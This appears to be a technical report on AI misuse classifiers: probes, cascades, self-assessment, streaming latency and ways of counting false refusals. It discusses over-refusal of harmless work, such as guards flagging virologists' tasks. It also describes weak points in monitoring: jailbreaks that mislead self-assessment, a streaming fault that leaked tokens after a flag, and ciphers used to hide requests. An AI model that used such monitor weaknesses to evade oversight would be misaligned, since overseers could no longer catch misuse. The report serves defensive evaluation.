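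They trained all their classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and tested them on prompts from a similar process and from red-teamers. Since a classifier in production can afford few false positives, they compared detection at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The costs below are their illustrative values:

| Method | Cost relative to the guarded model | Detection compared with separate classifiers |
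|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than one costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on an added question | 3% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to one costing 25% |

Averaging over all tokens works badly on long prompts, because a few dangerous sentences barely change the average. The moving average solves this with almost no extra compute by taking the highest smoothed score anywhere in the prompt. The added-question probe appends a question about whether the prompt contains harmful biological information, then reads the activations at the final token. It needs more compute because the model has to process the extra text.

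Of the stronger methods, retraining a single layer performed best for the compute it used. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement, so most of the useful information seems to be present already by the end of the model.

The study also tested cascades whose second stage was a classifier as large as the guarded model. The best first stages were the moving-average probe and the single retrained layer, which cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. But the large classifier alone has an overhead of about 100%, so a tenfold cut still leaves about 10%. At the 5.5% escalation rate that Anthropic later saw in production, a probe followed by a classifier of that size would have an overhead of about 5.6%.

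Some of these cascades were slightly more accurate than the large classifier alone, even though it checked only what a weaker model passed on to it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think the two models make different mistakes, so the first stage removes more of the second stage's false positives than of its correct detections.

The researchers stress one serious limitation of the study, which is that the red-teamers had attacked other models and other classifiers, so nobody had tried to defeat these probes directly. A probe inside the model under attack might be easier to fool than a separate classifier. Later red-teaming of the production system reduced this concern, at least for a probe backed by a Haiku classifier.

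### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has also put probes into production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-priced model, for requests for help with cyberattacks. Unlike Anthropic's production probe, these check only the input, and they read activations from a single layer in the middle of the model. They cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a Gemini model as the classifier.

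Long prompts were the main difficulty. A programmer can give Gemini a prompt of nearly a million tokens, most of it existing code, and a malicious request may take up only a sentence or two. A simple probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in such prompts. Training on long prompts largely solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory.

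Kramár and colleagues instead changed how the probe combines its scores. The design they selected slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes a weighted average of the scores inside it and uses the highest average as the result. Although they trained it only on short prompts, it missed 3% of attacks in long ones. Taking a maximum can cause false alarms on long prompts, because they contain more harmless text that might score highly. One design that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe.

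To compare classifiers on one scale, Kramár and colleagues combined all the error rates into a weighted average. A false positive on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and ordinary users are not. The results were close:

| Classifier | Weighted error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt | 2.21% |
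| Selected probe | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a prompt | 3.71% |

On these numbers, the probes perform better than only Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three language models, though they are described in one of the paper's chart captions as performing better than language models in general. The probe was weakest on disguised requests written by another AI model, missing 42% of them, about twice as many as Flash did.

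Google's cascade uses two thresholds instead of one. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is very low and flags it without further checks if the score is very high. Only prompts with scores in between go to a language model. This saves compute on obvious attacks, but attacks are so rare that the effect on the total cost should be small. It also lets the probe alone flag a user's prompt, which Anthropic's design avoids.

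With Flash as the second stage, the best setting sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. By the cost formula, however, sending 8% of average prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all. The two figures may refer to different settings, or the escalated prompts may have been much shorter than average, since the test data mixed brief questions with prompts of 900,000 tokens.

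Using Flash to check every prompt sent to Flash could nearly double the cost of the service. A check that costs one-fiftieth as much would add at most 2%, similar to Anthropic's figure. The comparison is rough because Google's number comes from test data and covers only inputs.

Finding a good probe took more effort than running one. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the best. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that automatically writes and improves programs, to try about 2,500 designs. Its best probe did about as well as the one they had designed by hand.

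### Sorting by topic first

Cunningham and colleagues contrast their system with OpenAI's biology filter, which is also a cascade but sorts exchanges by topic in its first stage. Its second stage is a reasoning model, which works through the exchange before classifying it.

Recognizing biology is easier than recognizing misuse, so the first stage can be small and should rarely miss. It is probably also harder to fool, since an attacker has to hide the subject of a request and not just its purpose. But even with a perfect classifier, the escalation rate can't fall below the share of traffic that is about biology. Anthropic's probe doesn't have this limit, because it can learn to pass harmless biology questions.

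Suppose 3% of a developer's traffic concerns biology and the reasoning monitor costs as much per exchange as answering does, which is about what the reasoning version of the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier cost. The overhead would be 3% plus the small cost of the topic classifier. For a biotechnology company that asks about little else, the overhead on its own traffic would be close to 100%.

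A topic filter therefore works best for a subject that few people ask about. It would save much less in cybersecurity because, as Kramár and colleagues note, harmful requests closely resemble ordinary defensive work and even everyday programming. A filter broad enough to catch every disguised attack would have to escalate much of the coding traffic.

### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

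Anthropic's newest monitoring method uses Claude itself, rather than a separate classifier, to check conversations for misuse (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then writes a brief assessment that users don't see. In it, Claude states whether the conversation may involve a harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with one sentence of explanation.

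Self-assessment adds little compute because the guarded model has just processed the conversation, and its intermediate results are still stored in the KV cache. The only extra work is reading the instruction and writing the assessment. The 2025 probe on an added question also reused these results, but it read a score from the activations instead of producing a written report.

Each assessment costs roughly the same, so the percentage it adds is higher for responses that took less work. If the instruction is 50 tokens long, the assessment is 40, and reusing the stored conversation is free, an assessment costs 0.75 units at the invented prices used earlier (3 units per 1,000 tokens read and 15 per 1,000 written). That adds about 1.1% to the long agent task, which cost 67.5 units to answer, but 7% to the short chat, which cost 10.5. In ordinary conversation, the assessment therefore has to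 be very short to keep the added cost low.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it labelled high priority. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they do not account for kinds of misuse that both miss.

The false-positive rate was 1%, which would be far too high for a system that refuses requests, since Anthropic's production classifiers flag about 0.05% of traffic in total. If one conversation in 1,000 were potentially harmful, self-assessment of a million conversations would correctly flag 780 and wrongly flag nearly 10,000, or about 13 false alarms for every correct flag. The priority scores make this more manageable, because reviewers can start with the most serious cases.

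Self-assessment has run since June 2026 on a large part of Claude's traffic and is available on every model from Fable 5 onwards. Anthropic uses its flags only for later review and, according to Business Today, still relies on real-time classifiers for blocking. A false positive therefore takes up a reviewer's time and reduces the user's privacy somewhat, since Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for investigation, but the user still gets an answer.

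Self-assessment should improve with each new Claude model, without Anthropic having to build a larger classifier separately, because the same model both answers and assesses. The most obvious weakness of this design is that a jailbreak that misled the model when it answered a request may mislead it again when it assesses the conversation. Business Today reports that Anthropic expects the method to miss some misuse by people who deliberately evade its safeguards. Even so, Zhang and colleagues write that it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and that Anthropic has used the results to improve the classifiers that block misuse.

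## Latency and streaming

Self-assessment uses compute, but users don't wait for it, because Claude writes the assessment after it has answered. A classifier that uses much less compute can delay every answer if it has to finish before the answer begins. Developers therefore have to measure latency separately from compute.

Two numbers describe how long a user waits. Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and seeing the first piece of the answer. Delay per token is the average gap between each token and the next. An answer of $M$ tokens is complete after

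$$t_{\text{total}} = t_{\text{first}} + (M-1) \cdot d$$

where $t_{\text{first}}$ is the time to first token and $d$ is the delay per token. A model that writes 80 tokens per second has a delay per token of 12.5 milliseconds. People read perhaps five tokens per second, so in a chat they notice a slow start much more than a slightly slower stream. A program that needs the whole answer before it can act is affected only by the total.

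Suppose a guarded model takes 600 milliseconds to read a prompt and produce its first token, and an input classifier takes 200 milliseconds to classify the same prompt. The first token appears after 800 milliseconds if the model waits for the classifier, but after 600 if both start together, so the classifier adds no delay. The classifier uses the same compute either way. The only extra compute from starting together is what the model uses on the rare prompts that the classifier blocks.

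The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an open guard model. Roughly, the system sends each prompt to the main model and the guard at the same time, and the guard's label determines whether the conversation is interrupted.

### Checking before, during or after display

Checking the answer is harder because it doesn't exist yet when the user starts waiting. A developer can check the whole answer before showing any of it, check it as it streams and cut it off if necessary, or show it and withdraw it later.

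In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed a version of the streaming approach in which a guard model checks each sentence while the main model writes the next one. The user sees a sentence only after the guard has cleared it. One check took 36 milliseconds on average. To estimate the delay, they replayed stored answers at various speeds, using an average answer of 160 tokens in 16 pieces of about ten tokens each.

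Their measurements are enough to compare the main arrangements at 80 tokens per second, leaving out the time the model needs to read the prompt:

| Arrangement | First text appears | Answer is complete | Text a user can see before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 13 ms | 2,000 ms | Everything |
| Check the finished answer, then show it | 2,036 ms | 2,036 ms | None |
| Pause after each sentence to check it | 161 ms | 2,576 ms | Sentences already cleared |
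| Check each sentence while the model writes the next | 161 ms | 2,036 ms | Sentences already cleared |
| Show text immediately, cut it off after a flag | 13 ms | 2,000 ms | Sentences already cleared and about 13 more tokens |
| Show the whole answer, withdraw it after a flag | 13 ms | 2,000 ms | Everything, until the withdrawal |

The 13 extra tokens in the fifth row are the ten in the flagged sentence plus the three the model writes during the check.

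Yu and colleagues report that their design delays the end of the answer by only 36 milliseconds. At the same speed, the first words arrive about 150 milliseconds late, because the system must wait for a complete sentence. At 20 tokens per second, the slowest speed they tested, a short first sentence of ten tokens takes half a second to write, so the first words arrive almost half a second late. Longer sentences would increase the wait in proportion.

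A very fast main model can write faster than the classifier can check. At 320 tokens per second, it writes ten tokens in 31 milliseconds, so a 36-millisecond check falls slightly further behind with every sentence. By the end of the answer, the delay had grown to 102.5 milliseconds, still much less than the 576 milliseconds added by pausing for every check.

Withdrawing an answer after streaming it gives the user the best experience, but it offers little protection against weapons misuse. An attacker can record the text as it arrives, and a company that receives Claude's output through its own software already has a copy. Withdrawal is also unsuitable for an AI agent that runs commands, since deleting a command's text doesn't undo what the command did. It makes more sense for content that does harm by staying visible, such as abuse on a public page.

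### Scoring an unfinished answer

Sharma and colleagues built Anthropic's 2025 output classifier by adding a linear layer to a fine-tuned language model. At each token, the layer turns the model's internal state into a probability of harm.

The system cannot take back text that the user has already seen, so the training shifts gradually from each token's own score to the running maximum, the highest score so far. The prediction at position $T'$ is

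$$p_{T'} = (1-\omega)\, s_{T'} + \omega \max_{\tau \le T'} s_\tau$$

where $s_\tau$ is the classifier's score at token $\tau$. The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training.

Suppose the tokens of a harmless answer score 0.02, 0.05, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.03. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would wrongly stop the answer at the third token, although the average score is only 0.16. If the training penalty (the binary cross-entropy summed over all five positions) uses each token's own score, it is about 1.1. If it uses the running maximum, which is the highest score so far, the last three positions all score 0.60 and the penalty rises to about 2.8. The earlier a false alarm occurs in a long answer, the more positions it affects and the larger the penalty.

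The running maximum makes the classifier's task easier on harmful answers. Once the classifier has given one high score, training doesn't penalize it for giving low scores to the harmless sentences that follow. Without the running maximum, training would push it to keep giving high scores through a closing paragraph about something else.

If the running maximum is used from the start of training, only the highest-scoring token affects how the classifier learns. Sharma and colleagues found that this could make training unstable, so they phase in the running maximum.

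Scoring every token takes little compute because the classifier caches its intermediate results. For the average Claude.ai answer, it processes 607 tokens in total, compared with about 185,000 if it reprocessed the answer from the beginning for every new token. The cache also keeps the delay small, since a classifier that is smaller than the guarded model and processes one new token at a time should usually keep up with the stream.

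Anthropic's later exchange classifier checks in batches, which requires fewer checks. A developer who does this must either hold back each batch until the classifier clears it or accept that part of a harmful batch may reach the user.

### Whether the stop comes early enough

A classifier that flags harmful answers only at the last sentence can be useless when answers are streamed, because the user has already seen the rest. Sharma and colleagues tested for this on about 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, of which their system blocked 96.7%. They cut each answer stopped by the output classifier at the token where the score first crossed the threshold. A language model then judged whether the text up to that point was already harmful by comparing it with an unguarded model's answer.

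Sharma and colleagues report 117 harmful fragments, which they describe as a failure to stop early enough in 1.17% of attempts. That percentage covers all attempts, including those that the input classifier blocked before any answer appeared, so the failure rate must be higher among answers that the output classifier had to stop. They don't report that rate. Late stops are also a significant part of what gets through, since only 3.3% of attempts went completely unblocked.

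The test assumes that the stream ends at exactly the token that triggers the flag. In Anthropic's first red-teaming programme, a fault in the software around the classifier let users receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag, which is roughly 95 words, or most of an average answer in the SentGuard test. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but investigators traced the result to this fault and found that the classifier had worked correctly. Sharma and colleagues concluded that red-teamers should attack the deployment software as well as the classifier.

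In the later probe results, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point in the answer, however late. They acknowledge that this may understate the share of attacks that succeed. The 1.4% miss rate for their probe is therefore a lower bound on how often an attacker would get something useful.

Smoothing the scores also delays the stop slightly. If a probe's score jumps from −3 to 4 when an answer turns harmful, a 16-token average takes seven tokens to rise above zero. At 80 tokens per second, the delay is less than a tenth of a second, which seems reasonable for avoiding stops caused by one stray token.

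Qwen3Guard uses the simpler safeguard of requiring two flagged tokens in a row. Unlike Anthropic's output classifier, it learned from labels that mark where the harm begins. To find that point, its developers had several language models continue each unfinished answer many times. They marked a token as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate model also classified the text so far as unsafe.

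The guard first flagged nearly 86% of 813 test answers in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the start of the harm, and it flagged the rest earlier or later.

### Accuracy on partial text

A classifier that decides early has less text to judge. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the streaming guard scores about two points lower on average than a version that reads complete answers. The loss is small, but the tests cover general harmful content, not determined attempts to obtain weapons information.

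Many open guard models were not designed for streaming. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) lists Llama Guard 3 and 4, WildGuard and ShieldGemma as unable to check individual tokens during generation. A developer can still run such a guard repeatedly as the answer grows, but each run is another chance for a false alarm.

Yu and colleagues counted a safe answer as wrongly flagged if the guard flagged it at any sentence. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged between 10% and 15% of safe answers on four test sets and 59% on the fifth, which also included the main model's reasoning. Their own guard, which they trained on partial answers, averaged 7.4% across all five. The comparison somewhat favours their guard, because they built the fifth test set from the same kind of data they used for training.

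Even 7.4% would be intolerable in a product, but these test sets contain far more sensitive material than ordinary traffic. The results mainly show that a false-positive rate measured on finished answers may not hold when the same guard checks every sentence.

### Measured delays

Yu and colleagues measured a latency of 36 milliseconds for a guard with four billion parameters, similar to the earlier timings for Llama Guard 3. Such guards can easily check one sentence while the main model writes the next.

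Guards that reason before they decide are too slow to check each sentence of an answer as it streams. GuardReasoner takes 792 milliseconds to reach a verdict, and in that time a model writing 80 tokens per second produces another 63. Checking all 16 sentences of the average answer would take almost 13 seconds, while writing the answer takes only two. A developer could run such a guard once, when the answer is complete, or only on exchanges that a faster classifier has already flagged.

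OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends filtering content before running the model. Developers can set the model's reasoning effort to low, medium or high. The guide suggests limiting reasoning time by choosing low rather than capping the number of tokens, because a cap could cut the reasoning short.

The guide gives no typical response time. If the model wrote about 230 tokens of reasoning per input, as the prompted Sonnet classifier did, generating them at 80 tokens per second would take almost three seconds. Faster hardware or a lower reasoning effort would shorten this, but probably not to the 36 milliseconds that a small guard model takes.

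OpenAI avoids some of this delay in its own products by letting users see the answer before the check has finished. Its internal reasoning monitor sometimes runs asynchronously, which OpenAI says keeps latency low while still allowing it to intervene if the monitor finds something unsafe. For images and Sora 2, its video generator, the monitor instead checks the output step by step and blocks it in real time. The extra delay is probably less noticeable there, since people already expect to wait for images and videos.

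These descriptions show how OpenAI limits delay but give no measurements of it. In Anthropic's paper, Sharma and colleagues make low latency a requirement for deployment, but their headline results cover compute, refusals and robustness rather than latency. Timings of open guard models are a poor substitute, because they usually come from short test prompts run on an otherwise idle machine. A production classifier may have to process a 20,000-token conversation on busy hardware where requests queue.

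An average delay could also hide much of the problem in a cascade. The probe in Anthropic's production system adds almost no time, but about 5.5% of traffic goes on to a second classifier. If the system held back text during that second check, about one exchange in 18 would be slower, but the median delay would barely change. A developer should therefore look at the slowest 5% or 10% of exchanges.

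### Answering a flagged request again

When a system passes a flagged request to a less capable model, the user waits for whatever the first model did before the flag, plus the second model's own time to first token:

$$t_{\text{wait}} = t_{\text{flag}} + t_{\text{first, second model}}$$

If the input classifier flags the request, $t_{\text{flag}}$ may be only a fraction of a second. If the flag comes partway through the answer, the user has already seen some text and has to start again. For example, a flag after 80 tokens, generated at 80 tokens per second, loses one second of generation.

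The second model may also start slowly in a long conversation. It can't use the first model's cache, so it has to read the whole conversation from the beginning unless it has its own cache. If it reads 10,000 tokens per second, a conversation of 20,000 tokens adds two seconds, for a total wait of about three. A less capable model often writes faster, which can make up some of the lost time in a long answer.

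If the system flagged 0.05% of requests, as Anthropic's did in its test on live traffic, a three-second wait for each flagged request would add an average of 1.5 milliseconds per request across all traffic. But the waits would fall mostly on people who work on sensitive subjects, and an agent that triggers the classifier at many steps of a task would wait each time.

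## False refusals and how they are counted

In Anthropic's test on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the classifiers flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of the people who sent those requests may have wanted help with a weapon, so the figure doesn't show how many harmless requests the system would have blocked. It is also hard to compare with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported a year earlier, because the two figures count different things.

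### Four rates from the same traffic

Suppose a guarded model handles 100,000 exchanges, and in ten of them the user wants help with a weapon. The model's training leads it to refuse 500 exchanges on its own, including eight of the ten harmful ones. The classifiers flag 60 exchanges, nine harmful and 51 harmless, and every flag leads to a refusal. The model would have refused 20 of those 60 anyway.

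| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate of the classifiers | Flagged exchanges ÷ all exchanges = 60 ÷ 100,000 | 0.06% |
| Added refusal rate | Refusals that only the classifiers cause ÷ all exchanges = 40 ÷ 100,000 | 0.04% |
| False-positive rate | Harmless exchanges flagged ÷ all harmless exchanges = 51 ÷ 99,990 | 0.051% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | Harmless exchanges flagged ÷ all flagged exchanges = 51 ÷ 60 | 85% |

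A developer could truthfully report any of the four numbers for this system. Counting the model's own refusals as well would give a refusal rate of 0.54%.

The false-positive rate best measures the burden on honest users, but someone has to read the flagged exchanges and decide which were harmless. The refusal rate requires no such judgement, because software can count refusals. It includes correct refusals, so it is an upper limit on the rate of false ones. If a system refuses 0.05% of traffic, it wrongly refuses at most 0.05%.

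Each rate also depends on whether the developer counts exchanges or conversations. A long conversation may contain dozens of exchanges, so a system that flags one exchange in 2,000 will interrupt a larger share of conversations. In a cascade, the rate also depends on the stage at which the developer counts. Anthropic's probe escalated 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so about 109 of every 110 escalated exchanges ended without a flag.

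Some rules, such as Anthropic's biology rules, deliberately cover harmless exchanges. Sharma and colleagues put a template around each conversation that instructs the input classifier to flag any attempt to teach Claude a cipher or a new language, as a precaution against hidden requests. The classifier should therefore also flag a novelist's attempt to teach Claude an invented language for a fantasy book.

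### The 2025 figures

Sharma and colleagues reported three rates, each for a different system:

| System | What the rules cover | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype that red-teamers attacked | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% of Claude.ai traffic refused |
| Improved version | The same rules as the prototype | False-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic |
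| Chemical-weapons version | Chemical weapons only | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |

The improved version cut the prototype's refusal rate by a factor of 25. To reduce false positives, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and varied the training data more. When they replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, fewer attacks succeeded against the improved version than against the prototype. The 44% rate was therefore not simply a result of making the classifier robust. But the red-teamers had designed their attacks for the prototype, and nobody had spent 3,000 hours looking for weaknesses in the improved version.

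The rate is lower again for the chemical-weapons version, at least partly because its rules cover one kind of weapon instead of four. It doesn't have to distinguish harmless questions about viruses or uranium from dangerous ones, so there are fewer harmless subjects it might block by mistake.

The 0.38% increase is in percentage points. If Claude already refused 1% of conversations, classifiers that raised this to 1.38% would increase refusals by more than a third. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, 0.38 points is 19 more refusals.

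Anthropic described this increase as not statistically significant. It calculated error bars for the refusal rates with and without classifiers as two separate proportions. By this method, if Claude refused 50 conversations without classifiers and 69 with them, the difference would fall just short of the usual standard for significance.

The lack of a significant difference is weak reassurance, because the sample was small and classifiers can only add refusals. If both systems handled the same conversations and Claude's own answers stayed the same, the classifiers added 19 refusals and removed none, which is very unlikely to be chance. The added refusal rate would then be between 0.23% and 0.59%, with 95% confidence. If Claude wrote new answers for each test, random variation in its own refusals could explain some of the difference.

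Probably few of the 19 refusals were correct, because requests for help with chemical weapons are presumably so rare that a random sample of 5,000 conversations would usually contain none.

### The 2026 figures

Cunningham and colleagues give refusal rates on production traffic for four systems, all with rules that cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

| System | Model it guarded in the study | Production traffic refused |
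|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% |
| Probe-first cascade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% |

Comparing the 0.050% with the 0.38% from 2025 suggests a drop of 87%, but the two rates measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals caused by a system that blocked only chemical-weapons content, measured on 5,000 conversations with free and paying users of Claude.ai. The 0.050% is the share of queries that a system with broader rules flagged during a month of traffic to a newer model.

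The difference in units could explain the whole drop. Suppose Sharma and colleagues counted a conversation as refused if the classifiers flagged any exchange in it, and the average conversation had eight exchanges. A system that flagged 0.05% of exchanges, and never more than one per conversation, would then interrupt 0.4% of conversations, slightly more than the 2025 system did.

The difference in rules has the opposite effect. The 2026 systems cover the same four kinds of weapon as the version with a false-positive rate of 1.74%, and the improvement over that version is about 35-fold. Neither comparison is sound, but they show how much the measured improvement depends on the baseline.

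In the 2026 table, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Most of the apparent progress since 2025 therefore came before the newer designs, between two versions of the system with separate input and output classifiers. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade had lower refusal rates than the final system but use far more compute. The probe may partly explain the final system's higher rate, since it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers in offline tests. Opus users may also ask different questions from Sonnet users.

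The four rates may not all come from the same kind of measurement. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe them all as refusals in the first week after deployment, but according to the main text, the 0.05% comes from the shadow deployment in December 2025, which blocked nothing. In a live system, people often rephrase a refused request and may trigger the classifier again, which raises the count. This doesn't happen in a shadow deployment, so the final system might have refused slightly more than 0.050% in live use.

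Measuring rates this low also requires large samples. To measure a rate of 0.05% to within a tenth of its value, a developer needs about 384 flags, or about 770,000 exchanges. A sample of 5,000 exchanges would contain two or three flags on average. Anthropic has more than enough traffic, but Cunningham and colleagues don't give the sample sizes. The gap between 0.038% and 0.036% is also too small to rank two systems that ran at different times.

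### Why most flags can be wrong

Like self-assessment, a classifier that blocks requests can be wrong about very few harmless ones and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Let $h$ be the share of exchanges that are harmful, $d$ the share of those that the classifier detects, and $f$ its false-positive rate. Then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{h\,d}{h\,d + (1-h)\,f}$$

If one in 100,000 exchanges is harmful, a billion exchanges include 10,000 harmful ones. A classifier with a 95% detection rate and a 0.05% false-positive rate would flag 9,500 of these, along with about 500,000 harmless exchanges. Fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct, even though it would classify 99.95% of all exchanges correctly.

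The result depends heavily on how common misuse is:

| Harmful exchanges | Correct flags per billion | Wrong flags per billion | Share of flags that are right | Share of traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 950,000 | 499,500 | 66% | 0.145% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95,000 | 499,950 | 16% | 0.059% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,500 | 499,995 | 1.9% | 0.051% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 950 | 500,000 | 0.2% | 0.050% |

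The last two rows differ tenfold in misuse, but the share of traffic flagged barely changes, so an outsider who sees only a refusal rate of 0.05% can't tell them apart. In both cases, the refusal rate is almost equal to the false-positive rate and is therefore a tight upper limit on it.

Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of their flags were right. With 95% detection and 0.05% of traffic flagged, about one request in 3,800 would have to be a real attempt to get help with a weapon for half of the flags to be right. That seems high for a product that people mostly use for writing, coding and homework.

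A few determined people can send many requests. In the public demo of February 2025, Anthropic counted more than 300,000 attempts in a week by 339 experienced jailbreakers. If those attempts had been mixed into a billion ordinary exchanges and the classifier had caught 95% of the attempts, the share of traffic flagged would have risen from 0.05% to about 0.08%, and more than a third of the flags would have been correct. The number of harmless users blocked would have stayed the same. The refusal rate can therefore rise or fall with the number of attackers, even when the classifier is unchanged.

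The share of flags that are wrong matters most when a developer decides how to respond to a flag. If the possible harm is great enough, it may be acceptable to refuse one answer because of a flag that is right 2% of the time, but it would not be acceptable to close someone's account on the same evidence.

### From single exchanges to whole sessions

People who use an AI agent for an afternoon may go through a hundred exchanges, and they will judge the classifier by whether it interrupts them at all. If false positives were independent of each other, the chance of at least one in a session of $n$ harmless exchanges would be

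$$1-(1-f)^n$$

At a false-positive rate of 0.05% per exchange, a session of 100 exchanges has a 4.9% chance of at least one false flag, so about one session in 20 would be interrupted.

False positives cluster by user and by session. Someone who works on vaccines will trigger a biology classifier far more often than someone who plans holidays. Within a session, the classifier reads the earlier conversation again at each exchange, so if one exchange scores just above the threshold, the next probably will too.

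If every false positive fell in a session where the classifier flagged all 100 exchanges, only 0.05% of sessions would be affected, so the true share lies between 0.05% and about 5%. More realistically, suppose all the false positives fall in the 1% of sessions that concern a sensitive subject. Those sessions would have a false-positive rate of 5% per exchange, and 99.4% of them would have at least one flag. Across all sessions, a developer would see a rate of 0.05% per exchange and 1% per session, but a virologist would find the product almost impossible to use for long tasks.

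A rate per session is also hard to interpret unless the developer says how long a session is. Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, can't be compared with 0.05% of queries without that information.

### What over-refusal tests contain

Researchers outside the large AI companies rarely have production traffic, so they measure false positives on public collections of prompts. Some of these contain ordinary requests, and others contain harmless requests that look dangerous.

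XSTest belongs to the second kind. Its safe prompts use alarming words in innocent ways, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, so a guard that reacts to single words will do badly on it. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), a guard called Arbiter wrongly flagged 4.80% of XSTest's safe prompts. OR-Bench also collects harmless prompts that sound harmful, and Sharma and colleagues used it with WildChat to set their thresholds.

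NotInject is a narrower test made up of harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) breaks down the results by the number of such words. IBM's Granite guard wrongly flagged 1.77% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.54%. Each group has only about 113 prompts, so the Granite figures represent 2 and 12 prompts, but the pattern suggests that these guards respond to the number of suspicious words without fully accounting for the meaning of the request.

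Alpaca consists of ordinary instructions, and WildChat of real ChatGPT conversations. *PGuard* (2026), a technical report from Alibaba, tests the same guards on all four of the larger collections. These are the shares of prompts flagged:

| Guard | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.65% | 0.30% | 0.24% | 10.32% |
| WildGuard | 1.07% | 8.64% | 0.62% | 5.47% |
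| PolyGuard | 3.82% | 8.72% | 0.55% | 14.98% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 10.46% | 4.50% | 0.39% | 9.95% |
| Qwen3Guard, complete text | 12.88% | 7.71% | 0.43% | 13.02% |
| GradSafe | 14.89% | 5.93% | 0.14% | 1.45% |
| NExT-Guard | 18.51% | 16.24% | 0.16% | 5.42% |
| SIREN | 25.75% | 19.07% | 3.59% | 6.26% |

The table lists the guards from the lowest to the highest average on XSTest and OR-Bench. Their order on WildChat is quite different. YuFeng-XGuard has the lowest average but flags 10% of WildChat. GradSafe flags the least of WildChat, despite doing poorly on XSTest. The rank correlation between the average and the WildChat rate is about −0.45. With only eight guards this could easily be chance, but there is no sign that guards that do well on the over-refusal tests also do well on WildChat.

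The WildChat figures are refusal rates, not false-positive rates, because some ChatGPT users presumably asked for things that a general guard is supposed to block, such as sexual or violent content. Anthropic's weapons classifiers flag far less of WildChat because they cover far fewer kinds of harm than the general guards, and because Anthropic chose thresholds to keep the rate at 0.1%. *PGuard* counts Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe, which raises Qwen3Guard's rates.

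Guards usually flag fewer harmless answers than harmless prompts. A question about how to kill a computer process may look alarming, but the answer is a list of commands. WildGuard, for example, flagged an average of 0.31% of answers on the two over-refusal tests. One exception is NExT-Guard, which flagged 58% of the harmless XSTest answers. A system that refuses whenever its guard flags either the prompt or the answer will have a higher false refusal rate than one that checks only prompts or only answers. Qwen3Guard's complete-text version flagged 13.02% of WildChat prompts and 3.94% of the answers, so the combined rate would be between 13% and 17%.

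### Why test results don't predict rates on real traffic

An over-refusal test concentrates the prompts that guards find hardest, and real traffic contains few of them. Suppose that one real prompt in 1,000 is harmless but looks dangerous. Guard A wrongly flags 10% of such prompts and 0.01% of ordinary ones. Guard B flags 2% and 0.1%:

| Guard | Rate on an over-refusal test | Rate on real traffic |
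|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.02% |
| B | 2% | 0.10% |

Guard B scores five times better on the test but blocks about five times as many people, because ordinary prompts are so common that its small error rate on them outweighs its advantage on the test. Guard B is still the better choice for a toxicologist whose questions all look dangerous.

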